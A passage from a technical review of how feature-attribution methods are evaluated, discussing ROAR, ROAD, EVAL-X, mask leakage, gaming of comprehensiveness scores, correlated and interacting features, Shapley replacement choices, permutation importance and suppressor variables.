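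3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set. Hooker and colleagues trained five each time, to even out the luck of a single run.
4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
5. Repeat with two control rankings that ignore the model: a random order, and a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how sharp an edge they lie on.

A steeper fall in accuracy means a better score for the attribution method. The new networks were trained on damaged pictures, so if they fail, it is probably because the damage removed the information they needed.

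Three popular methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels at every level of removal on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They were the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which is a gradient that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. Without retraining, all three had seemed to work, because accuracy fell quickly as their top-ranked pixels were removed.

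SmoothGrad, which averaged 15 noisy maps, also did no better than random, and it did worse than a single map when applied to gradients or integrated gradients. Two variants did far better than random on all three data sets. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the maps. Squaring a single map lifted the simple methods slightly above random. Squaring moves strongly negative attributions to the top of the ranking, so part of the poor result came from how the test ordered signed values. That doesn't account for the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues left unexplained.

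### The retrained network is a different model

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained models, but an attribution is supposed to describe the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels were either useless to the model or duplicated elsewhere in the image, in which case accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR to test its own method, concedes that ROAR is more a measure of how well a method finds the key features of the data set than of how well it describes the model.

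Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with a synthetic example. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they describe as the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until only the four informative features were left.

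They conclude that ROAR gave the right answer, but their formula for the data complicates this:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10.

The sign of z is the label, and a is zero for the 12 uninformative features. The term dη is random noise that all 16 features share in different proportions, and ε is separate noise in each. A least-squares model can use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The 12 features reveal nothing about the label by themselves, but the fitted model relies on them, so removing them makes its predictions worse. A model refitted without them can cancel the shared noise using only the four informative features. ROAR therefore correctly identifies which features the task requires, while the score without retraining better reflects which features the original model uses.

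The other common objection is that the test takes too much computation. With 18 ways of ranking pixels, five levels of removal, three data sets and five runs each, Hooker and colleagues' removal test required 1,350 trained networks. Few researchers have the computing power for that. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, which required 120 networks. That was still too many to train on ImageNet, so the paper used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. A paper may therefore present ImageNet heat maps beside a ROAR score from a different network trained on different pictures.

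### When the holes give away the class

Retraining also creates a problem that the original score didn't have. Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so the test blanks out that side. A new network trained on these pictures can learn that a blank area on the left means "left" and stay accurate without the object. ROAR then gives the good attribution a bad score because accuracy hasn't dropped.

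Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested how much real masks reveal about an image's class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, black-and-white maps of the removed pixels. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full pictures.

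They separate the leak from what the test ought to measure with an identity from information theory:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and a bar means "given". The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the quantity of interest, the information in the remaining pixels. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third cancels the second if the mask cannot be recovered from the altered image. When every removed pixel has the same grey value, anyone can recover the mask, so the third term is zero and the second is not reduced.

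To fix this, Rong and colleagues fill the holes so that the mask is hard to recover. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Some of those neighbours are usually missing too, so the software solves for all the missing pixels at once. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages. They call this method noisy linear imputation, and their metric ROAD ("remove and debias") uses it without retraining the model.

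To check this, they ranked eight attribution methods under various conditions and computed the rank correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
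| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The leak explains why the two orders of removal disagreed so much after retraining. It keeps accuracy high in both orders, which counts against a method when the most relevant pixels are removed first and in its favour when the least relevant are removed first. Integrated gradients averaged with SmoothGrad ranked last of four methods in the first test and best in the second. With interpolation, it ranked best in both.

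Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it. Scoring one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. They repeated the study on Food 101, with larger pictures and more than 1,000 trained networks, and report that the results support the same conclusions.

These are good reasons to prefer ROAD to ROAR, with some caution. The eight methods were all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so the agreement might be lower for a more varied set, and two tests can also agree because they share a bias. The leak also can't easily explain the disagreement in the second row of the table, because a network that has never trained on masked pictures has had no chance to learn what the shapes of the holes mean. That disagreement probably came from the strangeness of grey holes, which interpolation also reduces.

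### Blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo found one such bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). In the 2026 version of the paper, they blurred finished attribution maps and ran both tests again. The blurring used only the map, so it can't have added information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A second kind of smoothing, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby, improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76.

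Smoothing joins scattered pixels into solid patches, and solid patches take more out of a photograph. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with two masks that ignore the model entirely. These are the accuracies of retrained networks on a collection of bird photographs, where lower counts as better:

| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
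| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Both masks are random, yet the rectangle looks like an excellent attribution. "Worse than random" in Hooker and colleagues' results therefore means worse than randomly scattered pixels, and a different random control would have set a different standard. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* similarly reports that its method did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM, and that smoothing its maps almost closed the gap.

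The smoothing result doesn't prove that the smoothed maps are worse explanations. A speckled map may contain the right information but give a poor pixel-by-pixel ranking, and averaging nearby values could produce a better ranking from the same information. Many of the individual improvements were also small. But an author who reports a better ROAR or ROAD score for a smoother method should show that the comparison methods don't score as well when smoothed in the same way. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are along with the score.

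### Training on random masks

The leak occurs because the mask depends on the picture. A random mask contains no information about the class, so some researchers train a network on randomly masked inputs and use it to score every attribution method.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) did this to detect an extreme form of the leak. Some attribution methods train two networks together: one selects a few features of each input, and the other predicts the class from those features alone. The first network can signal the class through which features it selects. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96 per cent accuracy from a single pixel, because the pixel's position had become a code for the digit. ROAR can't detect this, because a retrained network can learn the same code.

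Their metric, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being hidden. At test time, the evaluator receives only the features that a method selected, and the evaluator's accuracy is the method's score. L2X scored 11.4 per cent on the digits, about the same as guessing. REAL-X, an attribution method introduced in the same paper, scored 86.7 per cent.

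REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X trains its evaluator, so its high score is unsurprising. A test with known answers is better evidence for REAL-X. Jethani and colleagues generated data in which one feature determines which of the others affect the label. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the comparison methods selected it 24 to 62 per cent of the time. However, REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than some of those methods.

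The evaluator is still a different model from the one being explained. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, avoid this by changing how the model itself is trained. In each batch they include a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its words, chosen at random. The same model then makes the predictions and is explained and tested, and a researcher can score the explanation of a single prediction, whereas ROAR can only score a whole data set of explanations at once.

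Hase and colleagues reject the usual worry that strange inputs make it unclear why a model's output fell. For one particular trained model, they argue, the output fell because someone replaced the words. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been normal is asking about a different model. They object to strange inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike any in the data, the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and the designer's settings.

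They illustrate this with a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. A test that replaces the word with a special mask symbol compares every prediction with the model's output for that symbol. The symbol never appeared in the training data, so the data did not determine that output.

The extra training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six data sets, but raised accuracy on texts with randomly removed words by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences in accuracy between ways of removing a word. These had been large for ordinary models, where filling the gaps with likely words from a language model often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best option, even though the resulting text should look the most natural.

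Comprehensiveness scores fell after this training. On the question-answering data set BoolQ, the score for random search, a simple method that tries many random explanations and keeps the best, dropped from 55.8 to 31.6 out of a possible 100. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. A large part of an ordinary comprehensiveness score may therefore have little to do with the evidence in the text. The ranking of methods can also change. On BoolQ, random search scored higher than LIME for ordinary models and lower for the specially trained ones, although the margins of error overlap.

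### Fine-tuning an existing image model

Training large image models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) fine-tune existing ones in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divide each picture into 16 patches and continue training with one random patch blanked out in half of the pictures. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 this way took about seven hours. They then test an attribution method by blanking out each patch in turn, recording how far the raw class score falls, and computing the rank correlation between the 16 falls and the total attribution in each patch. They call the average correlation over all test images the in-domain single-deletion score.

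The test removes only one patch at a time, so the fine-tuned model is tested on exactly the kind of picture it was trained on. The ranking of methods barely changed when noise or a blur replaced the blank patch in both training and testing (correlations of 0.99 and 0.96). Among the methods that work on an ordinary ResNet-50, a version of integrated gradients did best, but it scored only 0.25 out of 1. BagNet-33, a network designed to be easier to explain, scored 0.797.

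A single-patch test loses information about how patches act in combination. Hesse and colleagues defend this by arguing that any explanation has to simplify the model, and that no single level of simplicity is correct. The test also favours methods that work the same way. Occlusion with the same 16 patches would get a perfect score, as occlusion of single words did in Zhou and Shah's experiment.

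The paper offers several pieces of evidence that fine-tuning leaves the model nearly the same. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact pictures rose from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent. Its confidence in the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and another network, VGG-16. Grad-CAM maps from before and after fine-tuning differed by 0.047, compared with 0.193 between the two networks.

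VGG-16 is a lenient standard, however, because it has a different architecture. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random starts would be a harder comparison. Behaviour on damaged pictures, which the score measures, changed much more. With the most damaging patch blanked out, accuracy rose from 41.9 to 54.0 per cent. BagNet-33, which had the best score, also gained 4.2 points of accuracy on intact pictures, the largest change of any tuned network. Its score of 0.797 therefore describes a noticeably different BagNet from the one people can download.

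Fine-tuning had only a modest effect on how the methods ranked. When Hesse and colleagues ran the same single-patch test on the original ResNet-50, the ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the one from the fine-tuned model. The leader did change, from methods in the Grad-CAM family to integrated gradients. The test removes only one patch in 16, so it is weak evidence about deletion curves that continue until the whole image is gone. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes the model before scoring, and reports that its metric assessed explanations better than earlier metrics on several kinds of data.

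### High scores for the same explanations

Someone could also use a model's behaviour on strange inputs to distort a score on purpose, though all these remedies assume the distortion is accidental. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this with a classifier of film reviews and explanations based on its attention weights. They raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 by altering only how the system behaved on the inputs used for scoring. Its predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same.

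This is possible because comprehensiveness is computed by running the model on reviews with the highlighted words removed, which never occur in ordinary use. A model's predictions on ordinary reviews don't determine its predictions on these. On the same reviews, altering the model raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored on the unaltered model. Sufficiency rose much less, by 0.05 on average, mainly because the original model was already confident when given only the highlighted words.

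This result matters even if no one else does this deliberately. Hase and colleagues' experiments show a milder version, in which an ordinary choice about training moved comprehensiveness by 24 points. A comparison is much safer if every attribution method is applied to the same model and that model comes from someone with no stake in the outcome. The risk is greatest when a paper proposes a new model or training procedure and cites a higher comprehensiveness score as proof that the model is easier to explain.

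EVAL-X uses its own evaluator, so altering the model doesn't affect it in this way. Hsia and colleagues tested it with coded explanations of the kind it is meant to catch, built from the predicted label alone. They counted a drop in accuracy of more than 10 per cent as detection. With ten words per film review, the evaluator was 83.7 per cent accurate, compared with 92.5 per cent for the classifier, so EVAL-X missed the explanations. With one word per review, the evaluator was 61.5 per cent accurate, so EVAL-X detected them. EVAL-X can therefore catch crude codes like L2X's single pixel. But it measures whether the selected words predict the label, and words can do that without having influenced the model.

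Hsia and colleagues conclude that neither set of metrics is fit to be a benchmark. They don't accept that optimising a metric within its rules is cheating, because benchmarks are meant to encourage optimisation. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet required real advances in computer vision, but a method can raise its comprehensiveness or EVAL-X score without producing better explanations. They leave open the possibility of a sound metric, noting that researchers proposed and criticised many definitions of privacy before settling on a rigorous one.

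Zhou and Shah kept the classifier fixed and searched for the explanations that scored best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and these still identified most of the planted words. This seems to conflict with Hsia and colleagues' result, but that study left the explanations unchanged and altered how the system behaved when tested. A high comprehensiveness score is therefore better evidence for comparing explanations of one fixed model than for judging which of two models has the more faithful explanations.

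## Account for correlated and interacting features

Even for one fixed model, a removal score can mislead when features interact or are correlated. Features interact when the effect of changing one on the model's output depends on the value of another. They are correlated when they take related values in the data, whatever the model does with them. Either can happen without the other, since a model can multiply two unrelated columns or ignore one of two columns that always match.

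### When the model combines features

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers, f = max(a, b), with a = b = 1 and a baseline of 0. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives attributions of (0, 0), even though a and b are the only inputs. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the features. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

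The deletion curve is 1, 1, 0 whichever feature is removed first, with an area of 0.75, so a map that gives all the credit to a gets the same score as one that splits it equally. Insertion also gives the two maps equal scores, since its curve is 0, 1, 1 in either order.

If the classifier in Zhou and Shah's film review example needs only one of the adjectives "great", "superb" and "beautiful", every order of the three gets the same deletion score, as long as all three come before the other words.

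Deletion can still expose occlusion's mistake when there is another feature to rank against the pair. Let f = max(a, b) + 0.1c, with all three features at 1. Occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.1) and ranks c first, while the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and ranks c last. The deletion area is 0.85 for occlusion and 0.58 for the Shapley value, and lower is better. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software toolkit of evaluation metrics, warn that most perturbation-based metrics don't account for nonlinear interactions. The warning applies fully to metrics that remove one feature at a time, but only partly to those that remove many together.

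### A formula for deletion and insertion

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, worked out exactly how interactions enter these scores. They change the features one at a time from their values in one input to their values in another, and add up the model's outputs along the way, including the first and last. For n features the sum is

area = Σ (n − last(u) + 1) · Δᵤ, over every subset u of the features.

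Δᵤ is the part of the change in output that appears only when all the features in u have changed, and last(u) is the position of the last of them in the order. For the empty set, Δ is the starting output and last(u) is 0. For a pair,

Δ(a,b) = f(both changed) − f(only a changed) − f(only b changed) + f(neither changed).

When the input to max(a, b) changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each feature alone contributes 1 and their interaction contributes −1. If a changes first and then b, the formula gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2, which equals the sum of the outputs, 0 + 1 + 1.

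An interaction therefore counts only from the step at which its last member changes. To get a large insertion area, a ranking should insert all the members of a positive interaction early and at least one member of a negative interaction late. The Shapley value divides each Δᵤ equally among its members regardless of when they are inserted, so ranking by Shapley value may not give the largest area. In an example from Hama and colleagues, three features contribute 3, 2 and 1 alone, and features 1 and 2 have a negative interaction. If the interaction is −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1.

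| Order of insertion | Outputs, starting from 0 | Sum (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, as the Shapley values rank them | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 |

In this example, ranking features by their exact Shapley values scores worse than a different order. Hama and colleagues don't regard either the Shapley value or the insertion score as wrong, since the two weight interactions differently. They also prove that the two can't conflict when the model is additive or is an increasing function of an additive model, as logistic regression is. That proof doesn't cover deep networks, so when a paper uses insertion to compare approximations of the Shapley value on one, the more accurate approximation may score worse.

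Interactions also change the score that a random order gets. In regression, the outputs at both ends of the curve may be far from zero, so Hama and colleagues subtract the area under a straight line joining the ends. For an additive model, random orders then average zero. For max(a, b), every order scores 0.5, so a positive insertion score doesn't show that a method ranked the features well. Their deletion score measures how far the curve falls below the line when the features that lower the output most are changed first. For max(a, b), it is −0.5 for every order. The sum of the two scores averages zero for random orders, whatever the interactions. This sum equals the difference between the areas under the two curves, much like the degradation score.

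One experiment compared six attribution methods on a neural network that predicts house prices in Bangalore. Of the network's 38 input columns, 36 were binary. On insertion, Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, scored 0.628, integrated gradients scored 0.572, and random orderings of the features scored −0.020. On deletion, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients tied at 0.42. Kernel SHAP's lead on insertion took much more computation, with 120,000 samples compared with 500 steps for integrated gradients.

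### When features travel together in the data

Suppose a model's output is f = a, and a second feature, b, is an exact copy of a in the data. Both are 1 half the time and 0 the other half. For an input with a = b = 1, the correct ranking of features by how much the model uses them puts a above b.

Independent replacement removes feature *a* by drawing a new value for it from the data without regard to feature *b*. Some papers call this interventional, marginal or off-manifold replacement. Conditional replacement, also called observational or on-manifold, draws the new value only from rows that have the same value of *b*. The retraining test removes *a* from all the data and fits a new model.

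| How the tester removes features | Order a, b (correct) | Order b, a (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement: average output | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Conditional replacement: average output | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Retraining, where the label equals a: accuracy | 100%, 100%, 50% | 100%, 100%, 50% |

Only independent replacement distinguishes the correct ranking from the wrong one. But half of the inputs it creates after removing a have a = 0 and b = 1, a combination that never occurs in the data. These inputs do no harm in a model as simple as f = a, but they can in a neural network.

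Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs but, like inpainting, can restore what the tester removed, here by copying a from b. A model retrained without a uses b instead. The Quantus guidelines describe a similar problem, in which a retrained model may switch from one correlated feature to the other. A correct attribution will then change too, which can make the attribution method look unstable.

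The same choice also affects the attributions. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example to compare two versions of the Shapley value. With independent replacement, a gets the whole rise from the average output of 0.5 to 1, and b gets nothing. With conditional replacement, b raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 if it is learned before a, and adds nothing if it is learned after. The Shapley value averages the two cases, so a and b each get 0.25, half the credit, even though the model ignores b.

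Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. When they are not, a method can score better if it replaces features the same way the metric does, just as it can if it uses the same baseline. In the example, conditional Shapley values give a and b equal attributions, so a deletion test with independent replacement may rank b first and give those values a lower score. A test with conditional replacement would give both sets of attributions the same score.

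### The dispute over replacement

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement but estimated it with independent replacement because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent replacement in the first place. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers fed into a program. Those numbers cause the program's output, and changing one leaves the others unchanged, so they conclude that the calculation should ignore correlations in the outside world. They warn other researchers against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

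Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models, took αⱼ(xⱼ − the mean of xⱼ) as the correct attribution of feature j with weight αⱼ, and found that independent replacement came closer to it over 1,000 runs on each of several data sets. But the Shapley value with independent replacement gives exactly that formula for a linear model, so the experiments measured distance from one side's definition.

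In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues argue for conditional replacement. Their simplest argument is that independent replacement runs a model on inputs it never learned to handle. In one test, they generated points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden 0 or 1. In one point out of 100, the first five features read the opposite value, making the point an outlier. They trained a detector that found every outlier, then checked whether the first five features received the five largest attributions.

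With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. Independent replacement can mix values from two normal points, one reading 0 and the other 1, which produces a point whose features disagree. The calculation therefore created new outliers in the process of explaining one. This is strong evidence because the correct explanations are known from how the data were made. However, the test favours conditional replacement, since outliers of this kind are defined by a broken correlation.

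Frye and colleagues' other main example concerns hidden bias. They trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on any change in the output when the recorded sex changed. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of people. With independent replacement, the attribution for sex fell to zero, while conditional replacement gave the two networks similar attributions.

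A supporter of independent replacement can argue that zero is correct, because the new network no longer responds to the sex column. An auditor who wants to know whether predictions still vary with sex needs the conditional attribution. But a conditional attribution isn't proof that the network reconstructs sex from other columns, because any column correlated with one the network uses will receive some credit.

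Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that conditional replacement can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Their model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, it still received credit, and the other features' importance fell.

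They argue that the right replacement depends on the purpose. For a bank's loan model, an applicant wants to know what the model responds to. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and measured the fall in the predicted log odds of default. The ranking from independent replacement produced a much larger fall. This test is a removal score with the mean as its baseline, applied to log odds that are linear in the features. Attributions from independent replacement use the same baseline, so the score was almost certain to favor them.

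In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than independent replacement did at every point in the ranking. This is useful to biologists, who want to find the genes that drive the response rather than the ones a particular model kept. They also got similar results by fitting an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, and explaining it with independent replacement. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

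In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between independent and conditional replacement a catch-22. Independent replacement relies on impossible inputs. If one column is the product of two others, for example, changing it alone makes the product wrong. The attributions from conditional replacement depend on which columns the analyst lists. If a prediction rises by 1 only when both A and B are known, each gets ½. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, then A gets ⅔ while B and C get ⅙ each, although the model's predictions haven't changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could report different attributions just because they list different columns.

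*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third approach, using knowledge of which features cause which in the real world. It still replaces feature values by intervention, but lets each change affect the features downstream of it. Analysts often lack the causal knowledge this requires.

Independent replacement tests faithfulness more directly because it measures how the output depends on the numbers the model receives. It is also useful in practice when a correlation may break after deployment. Models that read *a* and models that read *b* behave identically while the two columns match, so only inputs where the columns differ can show which one a model reads. Conditional replacement suits questions about what information a prediction carries. Researchers still report both. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares results from the two versions on four prediction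 tasks using US census data.

### Shuffling one column at a time

Permutation importance shuffles one column across a whole data set and measures how much the model's error grows. It scores a column for the model as a whole instead of explaining a single prediction, but the replacement is independent, as in many removal scores for tables. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, illustrate the danger with a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. (This is Giles Hooker, not the Hooker who introduced ROAR.)

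One simulation used data sets of 2,000 rows, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In random forests and neural networks, importance scores from shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. In linear models, the ranking was correct. The error therefore depends on both correlated features and a flexible model.

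A simpler simulation explains the error. When the outcome depends only on x₁, and x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁, the training points lie near a diagonal line. Shuffling x₂ moves a point into an empty corner, where many of the forest's trees predict from training points at one end of the line or the other. The prediction therefore changes even though x₂ has no effect on the outcome. The importance score correctly describes the forest's behavior, but in a region that real inputs never reach.

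Hooker and Mentch tried three alternatives to ordinary shuffling. They shuffled a feature only in ways consistent with the other features, dropped it and retrained the model, or shuffled it and then retrained. All three methods ranked the features similarly. They also gave the correlated pair less importance than their weights suggest, because each feature can partly replace the other. In data on hourly bicycle hire, temperature looked important when they shuffled it without retraining but unimportant when they retrained.

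The most reliable remedy they know of is to remove correlated features together and retrain. In the example of a and its copy b, no model can do better than chance once both are removed, which shows that the pair matters. Removing both also solves the problem with max(a, b), even without retraining. However, group removal can't show which member of the group the model uses.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, make the same diagnosis and propose three replacements for unrestricted shuffling. One uses knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations among the real ones. In theory and in experiments, their methods reduced or eliminated extrapolation by the model. But realistic inputs don't determine how to divide credit between two features that carry the same information.

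### Correlated columns in a physics experiment

Hama and colleagues' second data set shows how deletion and insertion tests can produce impossible inputs when features are correlated. A neural network predicts the combined mass of two electrons from 16 measurements of a collision at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Only eight of the measurements are independent: the charge and three components of momentum for each electron. The rest, such as energy, can be calculated from these. A test that changes an electron's momentum but not its energy therefore describes a physically impossible collision.

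The replacement values came from another collision, chosen in one of three ways. The table shows the average insertion area (higher is better) for four of the six attribution methods, and the correlation between insertion and deletion areas for Kernel SHAP.

| Source of the replacement values | Kernel SHAP | Integrated gradients | LIME | Gradient times input | Insertion–deletion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
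| A similar collision with a very different prediction | 18.5 | 18.3 | 17.3 | 7.6 | 0.82 |
| A random collision | 30.4 | 28.4 | 27.0 | 14.7 | −0.28 |
| The average of all collisions | 23.5 | 21.5 | 11.9 | 21.6 | 0.59 |

Kernel SHAP led throughout, but gradient times input moved from last of the four methods to second when the replacement was the average. This is probably because the researchers had rescaled every column to have a mean of zero, which makes the average collision a row of zeros, the baseline already implicit in gradient times input.

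With random collisions, maps that did well on insertion tended to do slightly worse on deletion. One pair had an insertion area above 150, about five times the average for Kernel SHAP, because the network gave an extreme output for an artificial collision partway through the test. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both correctly identified the features responsible, so they scored very highly for explaining behaviour that no real collision would trigger. Choosing a similar collision instead of a random one keeps the mixtures closer to real data, and is an easy precaution for any table with correlated columns.

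Retraining was no better at separating good rankings from bad ones. On both the housing and the CERN data, the retrained networks' error rose almost in a straight line as columns were removed, so the columns ranked as important seemed to matter no more than the others. Hama and colleagues suggest that the attributions may have missed the important columns, or that the remaining columns could substitute for the removed ones. The second explanation is more likely for the CERN data, because half of the columns are determined by the other half and both methods had easily beaten a random order without retraining.

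### Features that help without predicting anything

A feature can also matter to a model while having no relation to the target, like the 12 features in ROAR's synthetic example that helped only by cancelling noise. Two sensors make a simpler case. One records a signal z mixed with noise η, and the other records only the noise:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η.

The target z is either −1 or 1. The model f = x₁ − x₂ predicts z perfectly, although a model given only x₂ could do no better than chance. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

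Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, extend this example, which Haufe and colleagues had used in 2014. In their version, the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best possible classifier has the weights

w₁ = α, w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂,

where α is a scaling constant. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice as large as the weight of the feature that carries the signal.

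Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, so x₂ should get zero. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP with either kind of replacement all give it a nonzero score. Four methods that use the correlations in the training data give it exactly zero. One of them, from Haufe and colleagues, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output.

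They also analysed removal tests, in which they set a feature's weight to zero and measured the rise in squared error. For the suppressor, the rise is α²c²s₁², and shuffling its values instead doubles that. In the two-sensor example, the model outputs z + η without x₂, so its squared error rises from 0 to the variance of the noise. Shuffling x₂ leaves the original noise in place and adds an independent draw with the same variance. In a single prediction, the suppressor can look as important as the feature that carries the signal. If z = 1 and η = −0.5, replacing either feature with zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.5.

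Wilming and colleagues present this as a challenge to faithfulness metrics, but a removal test should reward a map that credits x₂, because the model relies on x₂. Their definition of importance also fails for some interactions. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, so both would be unimportant under the definition, even though together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues say that nonlinear cases still need a clear definition of importance.

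Their objection is stronger against the conclusions people draw from a faithful map. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a high attribution for a protected attribute, such as sex, may mean that the model is removing the attribute's influence from another feature, and an auditor could mistake this correction for discrimination. Also, a doctor who changed a suppressor in a patient would not change the patient's actual outcome.

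The definition of importance also determines which method scores best on a benchmark whose important features are set in advance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods performed poorly on data containing suppressors. Its ground truth assigns suppressors no importance, so a method can score lower for crediting a feature that the model uses.

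## Score the attribution values as well as their order

Removal curves use an attribution only to set the order of removal. Suppose a model outputs f = 0.9a + 0.1b, with a = b = 1 and a baseline of 0. One map gives a and b the correct values, 0.9 and 0.1. Another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank a first, so both produce the outputs 1, 0.1 and 0 and a deletion area of 0.3. Li and colleagues give a more extreme pair of attributions, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). Deletion scores these the same too, although only in the second is the third value far larger than the others.

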